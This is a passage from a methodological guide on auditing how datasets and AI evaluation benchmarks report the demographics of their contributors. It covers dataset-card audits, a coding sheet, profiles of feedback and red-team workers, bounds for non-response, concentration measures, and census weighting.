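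The measurements are weaker for some datasets. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, yet the most common occupations of the men it mentions include several kinds of athlete. The program may have matched first names in the problems to celebrities, in which case the occupations would have little to do with the fictional characters. The word counts for CommonsenseQA do not have this problem.

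A study could separate the writers' effect on the questions from the source's by giving the same passages to writers of known age, gender and country and comparing what they write.

### Older audits of dataset cards

Many people come across a dataset through its Hugging Face page rather than a paper. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) checked all 6,758 datasets on the site on 4 July 2022 for cards. They found that 71.5% of the datasets had no card or an empty one, and they read a random sample of 321 of the remaining cards.

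Of these cards, 12% described the annotators, 18% the people who produced the source data and 21% the curators. If 12% holds for all the cards with any content, about 3.4% of the datasets on the site had a card that described annotators. This figure doesn't measure how many reported demographics, since a card could count if it mentioned only "Mechanical Turk workers". Some of the datasets without cards will have had papers that gave more detail.

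Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) repeated the exercise in March 2023 for *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. The site then had 24,065 datasets, and they analysed all 7,433 cards with content. Among the datasets with these cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had something in all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

A user is therefore more likely to come across a well-documented dataset than the site-wide average suggests. Datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. This doesn't show that better cards attract users, because a well-funded team may both write a good card and build a dataset people want.

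The measure used by Yang and colleagues is too coarse to show whether a dataset card reports contributor demographics. Information about annotators belongs in the section on how the dataset was created, but that section also covers why it was made and where the data came from, so a card can have text there without mentioning the annotators. Both audits also predate most of the datasets now on the site, so they are best read as a record of past practice.

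### A review of safety datasets that did not ask

The SafetyPrompts review does not provide equivalent figures for tests of chatbot safety. Röttger and colleagues recorded 23 pieces of information about each of its 144 datasets, including purpose, size, languages and licence, but not contributor demographics.

The codebook field closest to contributor demographics records whether humans, machines or both created the data. Another field allows free-text notes about the creators or sources, and a third lists the authors' affiliations. The review includes both parts of DICES, which have detailed information about their raters, but the codebook has no field that distinguishes them from datasets without any. The review therefore can't show how many safety datasets publish contributor demographics.

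Researchers wrote many of these datasets themselves, so their affiliations give a rough hint about some of the writers, though they show only where someone works. Of the 20 organisations with the most datasets, 16 are in the United States. The others are in Italy, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and mainland China.

An auditor often has to look beyond the dataset itself. Of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 in the review, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, so the people who wrote those items can be described only in the older datasets' documentation, if at all. Röttger and colleagues have published their spreadsheet, so another team could add a column for demographics without finding the datasets again.

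### Why the percentages can't be pooled

These audits can't be combined into one figure for how often datasets report contributor demographics. A paper whose only information about its contributors is the sentence "Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the questions" could count as reporting demographics in one audit but not in another.

| Audit | What it counts | How the researchers chose the sample | How they would code the sentence |
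|---|---|---|---|
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Annotation tasks | Keywords in titles and abstracts, 2018–2025 | Residence reported; age, gender, origin and education not reported |
| Kraft and colleagues | Benchmark papers | Popularity in September 2024 | Demographics reported |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | Dataset cards | Random sample of cards with content, July 2022 | Source producers described, if the sentence is also on the card |
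| Yang and colleagues | Dataset cards | All cards with content, March 2023 | Section on creation filled in, if the sentence is also on the card |
| Röttger and colleagues | Safety datasets | Suggestions from researchers, then references in papers | Created by humans |

The same sentence can count as a success in one audit, as a mostly blank form in another, and be irrelevant in a third. The audits' figures are 41% of benchmark papers (12 of 29), 12% of dataset cards and 7% of annotation tasks. Their average, 20%, has no clear meaning because each percentage counts a different kind of thing.

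The samples can also overlap. DROP appeared at an ACL venue in 2019, is one of the 30 popular benchmarks and could have had a card on Hugging Face, so a pooled figure might count it three times. A later audit, from October 2026, covers 16 resources and is more useful for judging claims of cultural coverage than for estimating a general rate.

When giving a figure for how often demographics are reported, it is best to quote one audit and say what it counted. For example, one audit found that age was available for 7.3% of annotation tasks in ACL-venue papers from 2022–2025 selected by keyword search. Shortening this to "7% of datasets" would be wrong, because the audit counted annotation tasks.

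### A coding sheet for one dataset

Someone who wants to know about a particular dataset has to check it themselves. The sheet below uses questions with set answers because Kraft and colleagues found that this format made it easier for new coders to start. They had first given outside coders a list of labels to apply to papers, and the coders took a long time to understand what the researchers wanted.

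| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which role does this sheet cover? | Prompt writers, validators, annotators or curators, with a new sheet for each |
| Which documents did the coder read? | Paper, appendices, data statement or datasheet, dataset card, metadata file |
| Do any items come from an older dataset? | No, or the name of that dataset, which needs its own sheet |
| How many people had this role? | A number, or "not given" |
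| How did the team recruit them? | Platform, vendor, students, volunteers, the authors, other, or "not given" |
| What does the documentation give for each characteristic? | A code from 0 to 4 |
| Whom do the figures describe? | Everyone recruited, only people whose work is in the released dataset, or "unclear" |
| What is the evidence? | The exact words and where they appear |

The list of characteristics should include age, gender, ethnicity, country of residence, first language, proficiency in the language of the test, and education, plus any others that matter for this type of test. The codes are:

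- **0:** the documentation doesn't mention the characteristic.
- **1:** the team says that it did not ask, or that it is withholding the answers.
- **2:** the only evidence is a recruitment condition or an indirect hint, such as "US-based workers" or "experts".
- **3:** the team gives a range, an average or a general description.
- **4:** the team gives counts or percentages for everyone in the role, including people who did not answer.

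Code 2 avoids the problem that the largest audit had with education, because "expert linguists" gets a 2 and "three people with doctorates" gets a 4. Code 1 distinguishes information that is stated to be missing from information that isn't mentioned at all, so the hypothetical 500-prompt test set would get a 1 for ethnicity and a 1 for its validators' gender.

Two people should fill in the sheet separately and compare their answers. The coders in the largest audit agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave age, but only 66.2% of the time on how annotators were recruited. When coders disagree, the paper's exact words usually show whether one of them missed a sentence or the sentence is ambiguous. Coders should not add up the codes, because in a test of local customs, a 4 for age can't make up for a 0 for country of residence.

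Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce part of a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators through the freelance site Upwork to label 15,000 comments for online attacks. Eight annotators were aged 18–29 and six were 30–39. Ten were women and four were men. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian, and one declined to give a nationality.

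Age, gender, country of origin and ethnicity each get a 4. Annotators described their ethnicity in their own words, and the paper lists the responses for all 14, again including one who declined. Residence gets a 3 because the paper reports only that the annotators mainly lived in their country of nationality.

These codes are excellent. The paper's title describes the comments as social media data from Singapore, but the codes show that none of the 13 annotators who gave a nationality was Singaporean, which vaguer reporting would have hidden.

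## Reading a published contributor profile

A profile can earn a 4 for every characteristic on that coding sheet and still mislead, because exact figures may describe the wrong people or only some of the right ones. Four questions catch most of these problems:

1. Which role does the profile describe?
2. How many of the people in that role answered?
3. Do the figures count people or items?
4. Which characteristics are missing?

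When reading a contributor profile, it works best to check which group it describes before looking at the response rate, because the response rate among annotators is irrelevant to a reader who wants to know about prompt writers.

### Five early profiles side by side

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares its contributors with those of five earlier projects. Four used human feedback, in which people compare or rate a language model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. The fifth used red teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.

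- Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people compare summaries.
- Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rate and rank answers from InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
- Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers' common sense define what counted as helpful or harmless.
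- Glaese and colleagues collected feedback from people in the United Kingdom.
- Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot and released the 38,961 attacks.

All five pools date from well before 2025, so they are not a guide to the people AI companies hire now. Newer profiles can be hard to find. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, summarises the demographics of Ouyang's contractors but reports finding no further information on annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work. None of the five pools was hired to write an evaluation dataset, but feedback workers do much the same job as annotators, and red-team attacks resemble the prompts in a safety test.

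| | Bai | Ouyang | Glaese | Ganguli | Stiennon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributors | 28 (see below) | 40 | Not given | 324 | Not given |
| Answered the survey | 28 | 19 | 533 | 115 | 21 |
| Women | 46.4% | 42.1% | 54.0% | 52.2% | 61.9% |
| Men | 53.6% | 47.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 38.1% |
| Under 35 | 46.4% | 73.7% | 48.0% | 25.2% | 42.9% are 20–29 |
| White | 67.9% | 31.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% | 42.9% |
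| Asian | 10.7% | 57.9% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 28.6% |
| Black | 3.6% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 8.7% | Not given |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 15.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Country | US 100% | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | UK 100% | US 100% | US 60%, UK 7%, Philippines 7% |

Several of these figures need checking before anyone compares the columns. Bai's apparent perfect response rate, 28 answers from 28 people, covers only part of a larger pool. Kirk and colleagues explain in a footnote that Bai published two profiles and that they used the one for the people who together gave more than 80% of the feedback.

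Stiennon's age bands start at 20–29, so they don't line up with the others. Ouyang's ethnicity percentages add up to 116%, presumably because people could choose more than one. The full comparison shows nobody without a university degree among Glaese's 533 respondents. That would be surprising in a group this size unless the team recruited only graduates or someone merged two categories, so a careful reader would check the original paper.

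### Which role does it describe?

Ganguli's red-team members wrote the attacks, chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the members used their own judgement. The published profile covers these people, so it is useful to anyone who wants to reuse the attacks as test prompts or study the ratings.

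The contributor profile describes the red team but not the reviewers. In a follow-up experiment, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, rated their success and tagged their topics. All the reviewers came from Upwork, whereas 307 of the 324 red-team members came from Mechanical Turk. Anyone who filters the dataset by topic is relying on the reviewers' judgement, and can't infer the reviewers' age or gender from the red team's.

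The ratings also show that the two groups' judgements were not interchangeable. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.32 among the attack's author and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. When the team reduced the scale to success or failure, kappa rose to 0.49 for all four raters and was 0.55 for the reviewers alone.

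*LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a family of dialogue models, does better at separating contributors by role. It has one table for the volunteers who talked with the models and another for the crowdworkers who labelled safety.

A profile of everyone recruited may include people who contributed nothing to the dataset. Of the 1,500 people in PRISM's profile, 104 completed the survey but held no conversations.

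### How many people answered?

Of Ganguli's 324 red-team members, 115 (35%) filled in the demographic survey, and 60 of those (52.2%) were women. That percentage may not hold for the whole red team, because the survey has no information about the other 209 people.

The share of women in the whole pool could be anywhere from 60/324 (18.5%), if none of the 209 were women, to (60 + 209)/324 (83.0%), if all of them were.

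In general, if *k* of *n* respondents belong to a group and the pool has *N* people, the group's share of the pool lies between these limits:

lowest share = *k*/*N*

highest share = (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

The gap between the limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which here is 64.5 percentage points. Further analysis of the 115 answers can't reduce it. The usual margin of error, about 9 points either way for a sample of this size, would be misleading because it applies to a random draw from the pool, and these 115 people chose to respond.

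The extremes are unlikely. If an auditor assumes that between 40% and 65% of the 209 people who did not respond were women, the range for the whole pool narrows to between 44% and 60%. This range is more useful, as long as the auditor states the assumption and gives some reason for it.

Nobody chose "prefer not to say" for gender in this survey. This doesn't show that everyone was comfortable with the question, since people who disliked it could have skipped the whole survey.

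Missing data also limits other claims about this pool. Ganguli and colleagues say that White people were slightly over-represented, at 79% compared with 75.8% in US census estimates. Their table gives 81.7% (94 people), and they don't explain the difference. Because data is missing for 209 people, the White share of the whole pool could be anywhere from 29% to 94%, so the census comparison holds only for respondents. The country figure is more reliable because it covers everyone on the red team, all of whom were based in the United States, rather than only those who responded.

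In Ouyang's pool, 19 of 40 contractors answered the survey, and eight of them were women. Another chose "prefer not to say/other". The gender of that person and of the 21 who didn't answer is unknown, so women could make up anywhere from 20% to 75% of the whole pool.

Other papers that repeat the figures tend to omit warnings like these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does mention that Ouyang's survey was voluntary and anonymous, but *Decoding Alignment* gives the percentages as if they described all 40 contractors. It also reports that 53% were based in South-East Asia, but the only South-East Asian country listed by Kirk and colleagues is the Philippines, with 22%.

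The 53% figure probably comes from the question about ethnicity, and someone then misread it as a place of residence. Besides the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States, Kirk and colleagues list seven countries with one person each, which together make up 39%. Seven is 39% of 18, so 18 people answered the question about country. No whole number of people out of 18 gives 53%, but 10 out of 19 does.

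In Stiennon's pool, four people from four countries make up 27%, so by the same calculation only 15 of the 21 respondents gave their country. Nine of those 15 (60%) lived in the United States, so the US share of all 21 respondents could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. Extending this range to the whole pool would require knowing the pool's size.

Some profiles use no answers from the contributors at all. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025), the team answers the ACL checklist's question on demographics by saying it didn't collect any. It then gives figures for Mechanical Turk workers in general from a 2018 study, such as 75% in the United States and 51% men. This is honest, and McMillan-Major and Bender recommend that kind of estimate when nothing better is available. But the figures were seven years old and describe the platform's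 workers as a whole, so the people who did this work could all have been women in India.

### People or items?

Suppose a team recruits 40 prompt writers, 20 women and 20 men, and collects 1,000 prompts. The profile says that half the contributors were women, and everyone answered. But four of the men turned out to be much faster than anyone else:

| Writers | Prompts each | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
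| 4 men | 160 | 640 |
| 16 men | 10 | 160 |
| 20 women | 10 | 200 |

Women are half of the contributors but wrote only a fifth of the prompts. If a chatbot answers 90% of the men's prompts well and 70% of the women's, it scores 86%. With equal numbers of prompts from women and men, it would score 80%.

The problem is concentration as well as gender, because 64% of the test reflects what four people happened to think of. A simple way to measure concentration is to square each person's share of the prompts, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The four men wrote 16% each and the other 36 people wrote 1% each, so the sum is 4 × 0.16² + 36 × 0.01² = 0.106. Since 1/0.106 is about 9, the dataset is as concentrated as one written by about nine equally active people.

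A limit on prompts per person, announced in advance, prevents most of this. With a limit of 25, the team would have received 460 prompts, 43% of them by women. It would then need more writers to reach 1,000. Recruiting them would take time and money but also bring in more people's ideas.

Real datasets can be just as lopsided. About 50 of Ganguli's 324 red-team members produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging around 620 each, compared with about 30 each for everyone else. By the formula above, the dataset is at least as concentrated as one written by 77 equally active people.

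Repetition makes the problem worse. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group starting with a given letter, changing only those two details. Mechanical Turk workers were paid for each set of five conversations, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn more.

Nobody can tell how many of the 50 most active members were women, because the survey was anonymous and its answers can't be matched to the attacks. Women wrote at most about a fifth of the dataset if all 50 were men, and at least four fifths if all 50 were women. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study how demographics affected the attacks, but they released a code for each participant, so outsiders can count how many attacks each person wrote.

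The hypothetical 500-prompt record has a milder form of this gap. Of its 40 writers, 21 were women, and ten writers produced 230 of the prompts, but readers can't tell how many of those ten were women. Adding a line such as "women wrote 48% of the prompts" would fill the gap without identifying anyone.

Some profiles count survey responses rather than people or items. *LaMDA* warns that its figures count repeat participants more than once, because several volunteers took part in multiple sessions and the team had removed the information needed to recognise them. Someone who completed the survey at three sessions would appear as three people of the same age and gender.

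Counts of countries need similar care. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the diversity of people giving feedback to OpenAI improved significantly once users in 193 countries could do so. That figure is the number of countries where users could give feedback, and it would be the same if 95% of the feedback came from three of them.

### What is missing?

Readers tend to judge a profile by what it includes, so it helps to list the characteristics that matter for this type of test before reading it. Ganguli's survey covered gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, which is more than most cover. But the survey table has no row for religion or political views, even though discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics in the attacks that reviewers tagged. It also omits first language and region within the United States.

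Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they also lacked information about workers' expertise. Some workers asked the chatbot how to make bombs or methamphetamine and then had to judge how harmful the reply was. The team didn't know whether these workers understood enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from nonsense.

The team also saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. They suggest that sharing the task with more specialists might have produced some. A dataset that lacks one kind of contributor may therefore also lack the prompts they would have written, and readers could not detect that gap from the demographics alone.

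The demographics paragraph in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* gives the gender, ethnicity and age of the 35 annotators, with a median age of 34, but not their country. Readers can overlook a missing characteristic like this when a related one is reported. The paragraph says that 20 annotators were Black, but they could have been teaching in Birmingham, Atlanta or Nairobi, where ideas of what a good tutor does are very different.

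The rough gender balance in the same team's final figures came from deliberately recruiting seven extra men. Only seven of the other 28 annotators were men, so anyone who repeats the study with ordinary recruitment should expect a group made up mostly of women.

A zero and a blank mean different things. In the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, "0.0%" means that the profile included the category and nobody was in it. A dash means that they give no figure, as with Black contributors in Stiennon's pool, so a reader shouldn't read it as zero.

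### The Haber record, line by line

The record by Haber and colleagues, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce it, also describes languages, training and how the work was organised. Readers learn more from the four questions than from the codes.

**Role.** The 14 annotators marked attacks, whom each attack targeted, and which languages each comment used. They did not write the comments, so their profile doesn't describe the social media users who did. It also doesn't cover everyone who decided the labels. In 3.9% of cases, or about 585 of the 15,000 comments, the three annotators all disagreed about the language, and the team chose the label through "expert annotation". The profile doesn't identify those experts.

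All 14 annotators completed the survey, and only one declined to give a nationality. Eleven of the other 13 are Indonesian, so the true Indonesian share is either 79% (11 of 14) or 86% (12 of 14).

Three annotators judged each comment, for a total of 45,000 judgements, or about 3,200 per person if all the annotators shared the work equally. They probably didn't, because the comments came in six batches and between 10 and 14 annotators worked on each batch. The record doesn't give the number of judgements per person.

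This matters most for language. Twelve annotators were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian, but only six had at least an intermediate level of Malay, which is an official language of Singapore. Suppose the team had assigned annotators to comments at random. The chance that at least two of the three knew Malay would then be:

(15 × 8 + 20)/364 = 38%

Here 364 is the number of ways to choose three people from 14. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six Malay speakers, each combined with one of the eight others, and 20 ways to choose three Malay speakers. So for most Malay comments, people with little or no Malay could have outvoted the one person who understood it properly. The team may well have avoided this by matching annotators to languages. Indonesian and Malay are also closely related, so the risk is smaller than for, say, Korean. But a user who cares about Malay should look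 for the assignment rule before trusting those labels.

The passage doesn't report the annotators' religion, which would be useful for judging attacks on religious groups, or whether they had been targets of online attacks themselves.

Annotators' backgrounds could still affect the labels, even though Haber and colleagues trained the annotators and told them to apply detailed guidelines rather than their own beliefs. If the guidelines had worked perfectly, 14 people from anywhere would have produced the same labels. But all three annotators agreed on only 49.4% of the comments when deciding whether there was an attack. Two of the three agreed on the rest, as the paper notes, but that is inevitable with three people and two possible answers. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, so the guidelines clearly helped, but they left plenty of room for personal judgement.

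### Profiles of experts

When experts write or check a test, the profile may focus on their qualifications and leave out most other details. For example, the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* describes how vendors vetted its 49 experts and how long they had worked. The same four questions apply to such a profile, but the likely mistakes are different.

Counts of industries or countries can make a group of contributors look more broadly spread than it is. Forty-nine experts in 12 industries is about four per industry on average, so one person's habits could shape a large part of the questions on insurance or construction. In a hypothetical medical test written by "80 doctors from 20 countries", 61 of the doctors could work in one country, with a single doctor in each of the other 19. A table of doctors by country would show how they are distributed, and adding a table of questions by country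 would be better still.

The country where an expert practices often matters more than their nationality. A doctor who was born in Ghana but trained and works in Toronto will probably recommend drugs that Canadian pharmacies stock. The language experts normally work in is also worth checking, because a cardiologist may know the medicine well but never have explained it to a patient in English.

Roles are often unclear in a profile because "expert" can mean the people who wrote the questions, those who checked them, or both. *HyperBrowseComp* chose its validators from its best question writers, so one profile could cover both roles. That profile would still need to state how many people did each job and whether anyone checked their own questions. When separate experts check the questions, they need their own profile. If they all trained at the same hospital, for instance, they may reject unusual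 but correct answers from elsewhere.

In a short expert profile from 2026, Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe the 12 people who coded papers for their audit. The coders were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Five were women and seven were men. They came from Italy, Germany, India, China and Russia, though the paper doesn't say how many from each, and all were fluent in English. The profile doesn't give their ages.

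Unusually, it also includes the hours worked. The professors contributed about 10 hours in total, while postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". This could mean 50 hours per person or 50 hours per group, which changes the picture considerably:

| | People | Hours, if 50 per person | Hours, if 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
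| Professors | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Doctoral students | 6 | 300 | 50 |
| Master's students | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 12 | 510 | 160 |

The team estimated the cost at 6,300 euros, based on standard German rates for academic staff. That comes to about 12 euros an hour for 510 hours, which is implausibly low for researchers, or 39 euros an hour for 160 hours, so the 160-hour reading is more likely. On that reading, the six doctoral students were half of the annotators but did less than a third of the work, and the two master's students together did as much as all six doctoral students. Neither reading shows how the hours were split between the five women and the seven men.

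## Testing a claim that contributors represent a population

Suppose a team asks 1,000 people whether a chatbot's replies are acceptable and describes the group as "representative of adults in our country". All 1,000 gave their gender, and 70% are men. Among all adults in the country, 52% are men and 48% are women.

A reader needs to know what the team meant by "representative" before testing the claim. If it means that the group matches the country's proportions, the claim is false. It could still be true in a looser sense, since 300 women are enough to show much of the variation in women's answers.

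### Same proportions or full range

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call the stricter meaning of "represent" "reflection" and the looser one "coverage". A team claiming reflection needs official population figures and its contributors' proportions in the same categories. A team claiming coverage needs a list of the groups that should be present and a count of contributors in each. Population figures matter less for coverage, because a team may deliberately recruit equal numbers from a large group and a small one.

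One of the measures they suggest for coverage is Shannon entropy, which rises as people spread more evenly over the categories:

*H* = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is each category's share of the contributors. The entropy *H* is 0.61 for 70% men and 30% women, 0.69 for an even split, and 0 for a group of only men. Entropy can't be used to detect a group that is missing from the list of categories.

Authors of dataset papers mostly have coverage in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS in 2021. They found that 61% described their data in terms of coverage and 14% in terms of mirroring a population, while 9% asserted representativeness without justifying it. (A paper could count more than once.)

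They also used US census data to test what each kind of sample is good for. They trained simple models on samples of 31,306 people to predict the incomes of people in California. One sample matched the state's proportions on age, sex and race. Another was chosen to include more people with unusual combinations of characteristics.

The matched sample gave better predictions for Californians overall, with a mean squared error of 0.79 compared with 0.83. The coverage sample reduced the disparity between predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16, where 0 means no disparity. It also did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico).

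Predicting incomes is very different from grading chatbots, but the trade-off probably applies to both. A team that wants one average score for a country should match its contributors to the country's proportions. If it wants to know whether a chatbot fails a small group, or expects people elsewhere to use the test, it has more reason to aim for coverage.

### Six steps

The rest of this test is for claims of reflection.

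1. Name the target population, with a place, a date and an age range. A claim about "users" fails at this step unless someone knows who the users are.
2. Find official figures for that population, usually from a census or a large government survey.
3. Put the contributors' answers and the official figures into the same categories, and note who drops out in the process.
4. Compare the proportions for one characteristic at a time.
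5. Compare combinations, such as women over 65 or Asian men under 25.
6. Check how many items or ratings each person contributed, then repeat the comparison with items instead of people.

If some contributors didn't answer the demographic questions, the comparison describes only those who did, and the limits for non-response apply to everyone else.

The fourth step isn't enough, even though teams usually publish single characteristics, because a panel can match a population on each characteristic and still leave out combinations of them. Suppose that half of a population are women, half are over 45, and the four combinations are equally common. A panel of 50 younger men and 50 older women would match this population exactly on gender and on age, but it would contain no younger women or older men, who make up half the population.

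### A number for the mismatch

Total variation distance summarises how far two sets of proportions differ:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s* − *p*|

For each category, *s* is the share of contributors and *p* is the share of the population. In the example at the start, the share of men is 0.18 too high and the share of women is 0.18 too low:

*D* = ½ (|0.70 − 0.52| + |0.30 − 0.48|) = 0.18

The distance is the smallest share of contributors that the team would have to replace to match the population. Here, that means replacing 180 of the 700 men with women. The panel of younger men and older women has a distance of 0 on gender, 0 on age and 0.5 on the two combined.

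There is no agreed cut-off for an acceptable distance, and chance alone produces some mismatch. A random sample of 1,000 people from the invented country would usually be within about three percentage points of 52% men, so an 18-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Chance produces a larger distance when there are more categories. If an auditor divided 300 randomly drawn people among 48 equally common combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, the average distance would be about 0.16. An auditor who reports a distance should therefore also report the number of people and categories.

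### Weighting and what it costs

The team can correct the imbalance without recruiting anyone, by making each woman's answer count for more and each man's for less. The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the contributors:

*w* = *p*/*s*

Each man gets a weight of 0.52/0.70, or about 0.743, and each woman gets 0.48/0.30, or 1.6. If 60% of the men and 80% of the women find the chatbot's replies acceptable, the unweighted result is 66% and the weighted result is 69.6%.

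Weighting has a price, because the result now depends more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

*n*(effective) = (Σ *w*)²/Σ *w*²

The sums are over all contributors. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 700 × 0.743² + 300 × 1.6², or about 1,154. The effective sample size is 1,000²/1,154, or about 866. The team has lost as much precision as if 134 people had dropped out, which is a reasonable loss for removing an 18-point imbalance. The formula is approximate and works best when answers vary about as much in one group as in another.

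Weighting reduces the effective sample size more sharply as a group's share of the contributors gets smaller. If the 1,000 contributors included one woman, her weight would be 480 and the effective sample size would be about 4. If they included none, the weight for women would be 0.48/0, which is undefined, and there would be no answers to apply it to. Teams often deal with an empty category by merging it with a neighbouring one, for example by letting women aged 55–64 stand in for women aged 45–54. This assumes that the two groups would have given the same answers.

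Weighting also can't correct a difference in a characteristic that nobody recorded. Suppose half the country lives in cities, and 80% of city residents think it's fine to return a neighbour's pot empty, compared with 40% of rural residents. The true figure for the country is 60%. If 90% of the team's contributors live in cities, the team's estimate will be 76%. Weighting by gender won't change this estimate if men and women on the panel are equally likely to live in cities, even though the weighted panel will match the census on gender.

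### Weighting annotators

Weighting can change which answer a test counts as correct. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but a team's nine annotators include six As and three Bs. One A and all three Bs call a comment offensive, which is four votes out of nine, so the majority label is "not offensive". To match the population, each A should get a weight of 0.75 and each B a weight of 1.5. "Offensive" then has 5.25 of the 9 weighted votes, or 58%, so the label changes to "offensive".

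*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction on training data. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) starts with the same weights, multiplies them all by a constant to bring them close to whole numbers, and copies each rating until it appears that many times. In the example, multiplying by 4/3 turns 0.75 and 1.5 into 1 and 2, so every rating from a B appears twice.

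The researchers began with 3,000 real tweets, each with labels from several people for offensive language and hate speech. They then invented the two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. For each size of gap, they made four training sets:

| Training set | Ratings per tweet from type A | Ratings per tweet from type B |
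|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

They trained a language model on each set and measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive matched the share of people who had called it offensive. With the unbalanced sets, calibration error grew as the two types differed more. With PAIR, it stayed close to the error for the set that matched the population.

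The correction hardly affected accuracy. In a yes-or-no score, a tweet counts as offensive whether 70% or 90% of people find it offensive, so a model can estimate that percentage badly and still get the label right.

For hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the original labels, PAIR brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, but there were signs of improvement on the 360 tweets that had divided annotators most evenly. This is encouraging because the choice of annotators is most likely to change the label on those tweets.

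By Kish's formula, the corrected set's 12 ratings per tweet are about as precise as 8 ratings from different people, because the three Bs' ratings are each counted twice. If one of them misread a tweet, that mistake is counted twice too.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers created the difference between the groups and knew exactly who belonged to which. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used are related to the ratings. In real datasets, age and gender are only weakly related to individual ratings, so a team that weights by them should expect a much smaller benefit.

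### PRISM: one dataset, two claims

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM conversations partly to widen the range of people who give feedback on chatbots. The 1,500 participants both wrote prompts and rated the replies, and the paper documents them unusually well, though PRISM isn't an evaluation dataset in the narrow sense. Kirk and colleagues describe the whole group as geographically diverse, a claim of coverage, and two national samples as "census-representative", a claim of reflection.

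The often-repeated figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born, and the corresponding figure for where they lived is 38. The published table lists only 74 birthplaces and 37 places of residence, so both totals seem to include the row for people who preferred not to say. Of the 74 birthplaces, 23 have only one participant.

Nearly half of PRISM's participants came from the UK and US studies, and none reported living in India, China or Nigeria, which together have more than a third of the world's population. A total variation distance is always at least as large as the population share of the empty categories, so PRISM's distance from the world's population by country of residence is above 0.33. The PRISM paper acknowledges that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

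These gaps come largely from the pool of available workers. Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to seek fluent English speakers who lived in the country where they were born. In Africa, all 6,584 eligible workers lived in South Africa. To keep the largest national pools from dominating the sample, the team ran 33 separate studies and limited each country other than the UK and the US to 100 places. It balanced gender in 25 of the 31 studies outside those two countries. Some of the others had too few active workers to do so without risking their privacy.

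### The UK and US samples against the census

For the UK and the US, the team bought Prolific's representative samples, which match simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's smallest such sample was 300 people, so the team opened 300 places in each country. It ended up with 341 people in the UK study and 386 in the US study. (An appendix gives these two numbers the other way round, but the table of residence fits this order.)

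The extra people took part because of two cyberattacks on the team's website. Participants lost their connection, their places expired, and other people with the same demographics filled those places. Many of the original participants then came back and finished.

Kirk and colleagues give two more reasons why the samples might not match the census. Prolific matches each characteristic separately, not in combination. It also gives a place to someone from another group if it stays empty for too long, which can happen with places for people over 65.

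To compare the samples with recent census data, the team had to align the categories. Participants across PRISM had described their ethnicity in their own words, which produced 264 different answers. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these into groups but made mistakes, such as classifying "american" as White. Two of the researchers then checked the answers, agreed on 94% of them and discussed the rest. Where an answer was ambiguous, they used the participant's Prolific profile, or recorded no ethnicity if the profile didn't help.

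The comparison excluded anyone without full demographics, anyone who was non-binary (because the census figures had no such category), and anyone who hadn't held at least one conversation of each type. These exclusions removed 20% of the two samples, leaving 283 people in the UK and 297 in the US.

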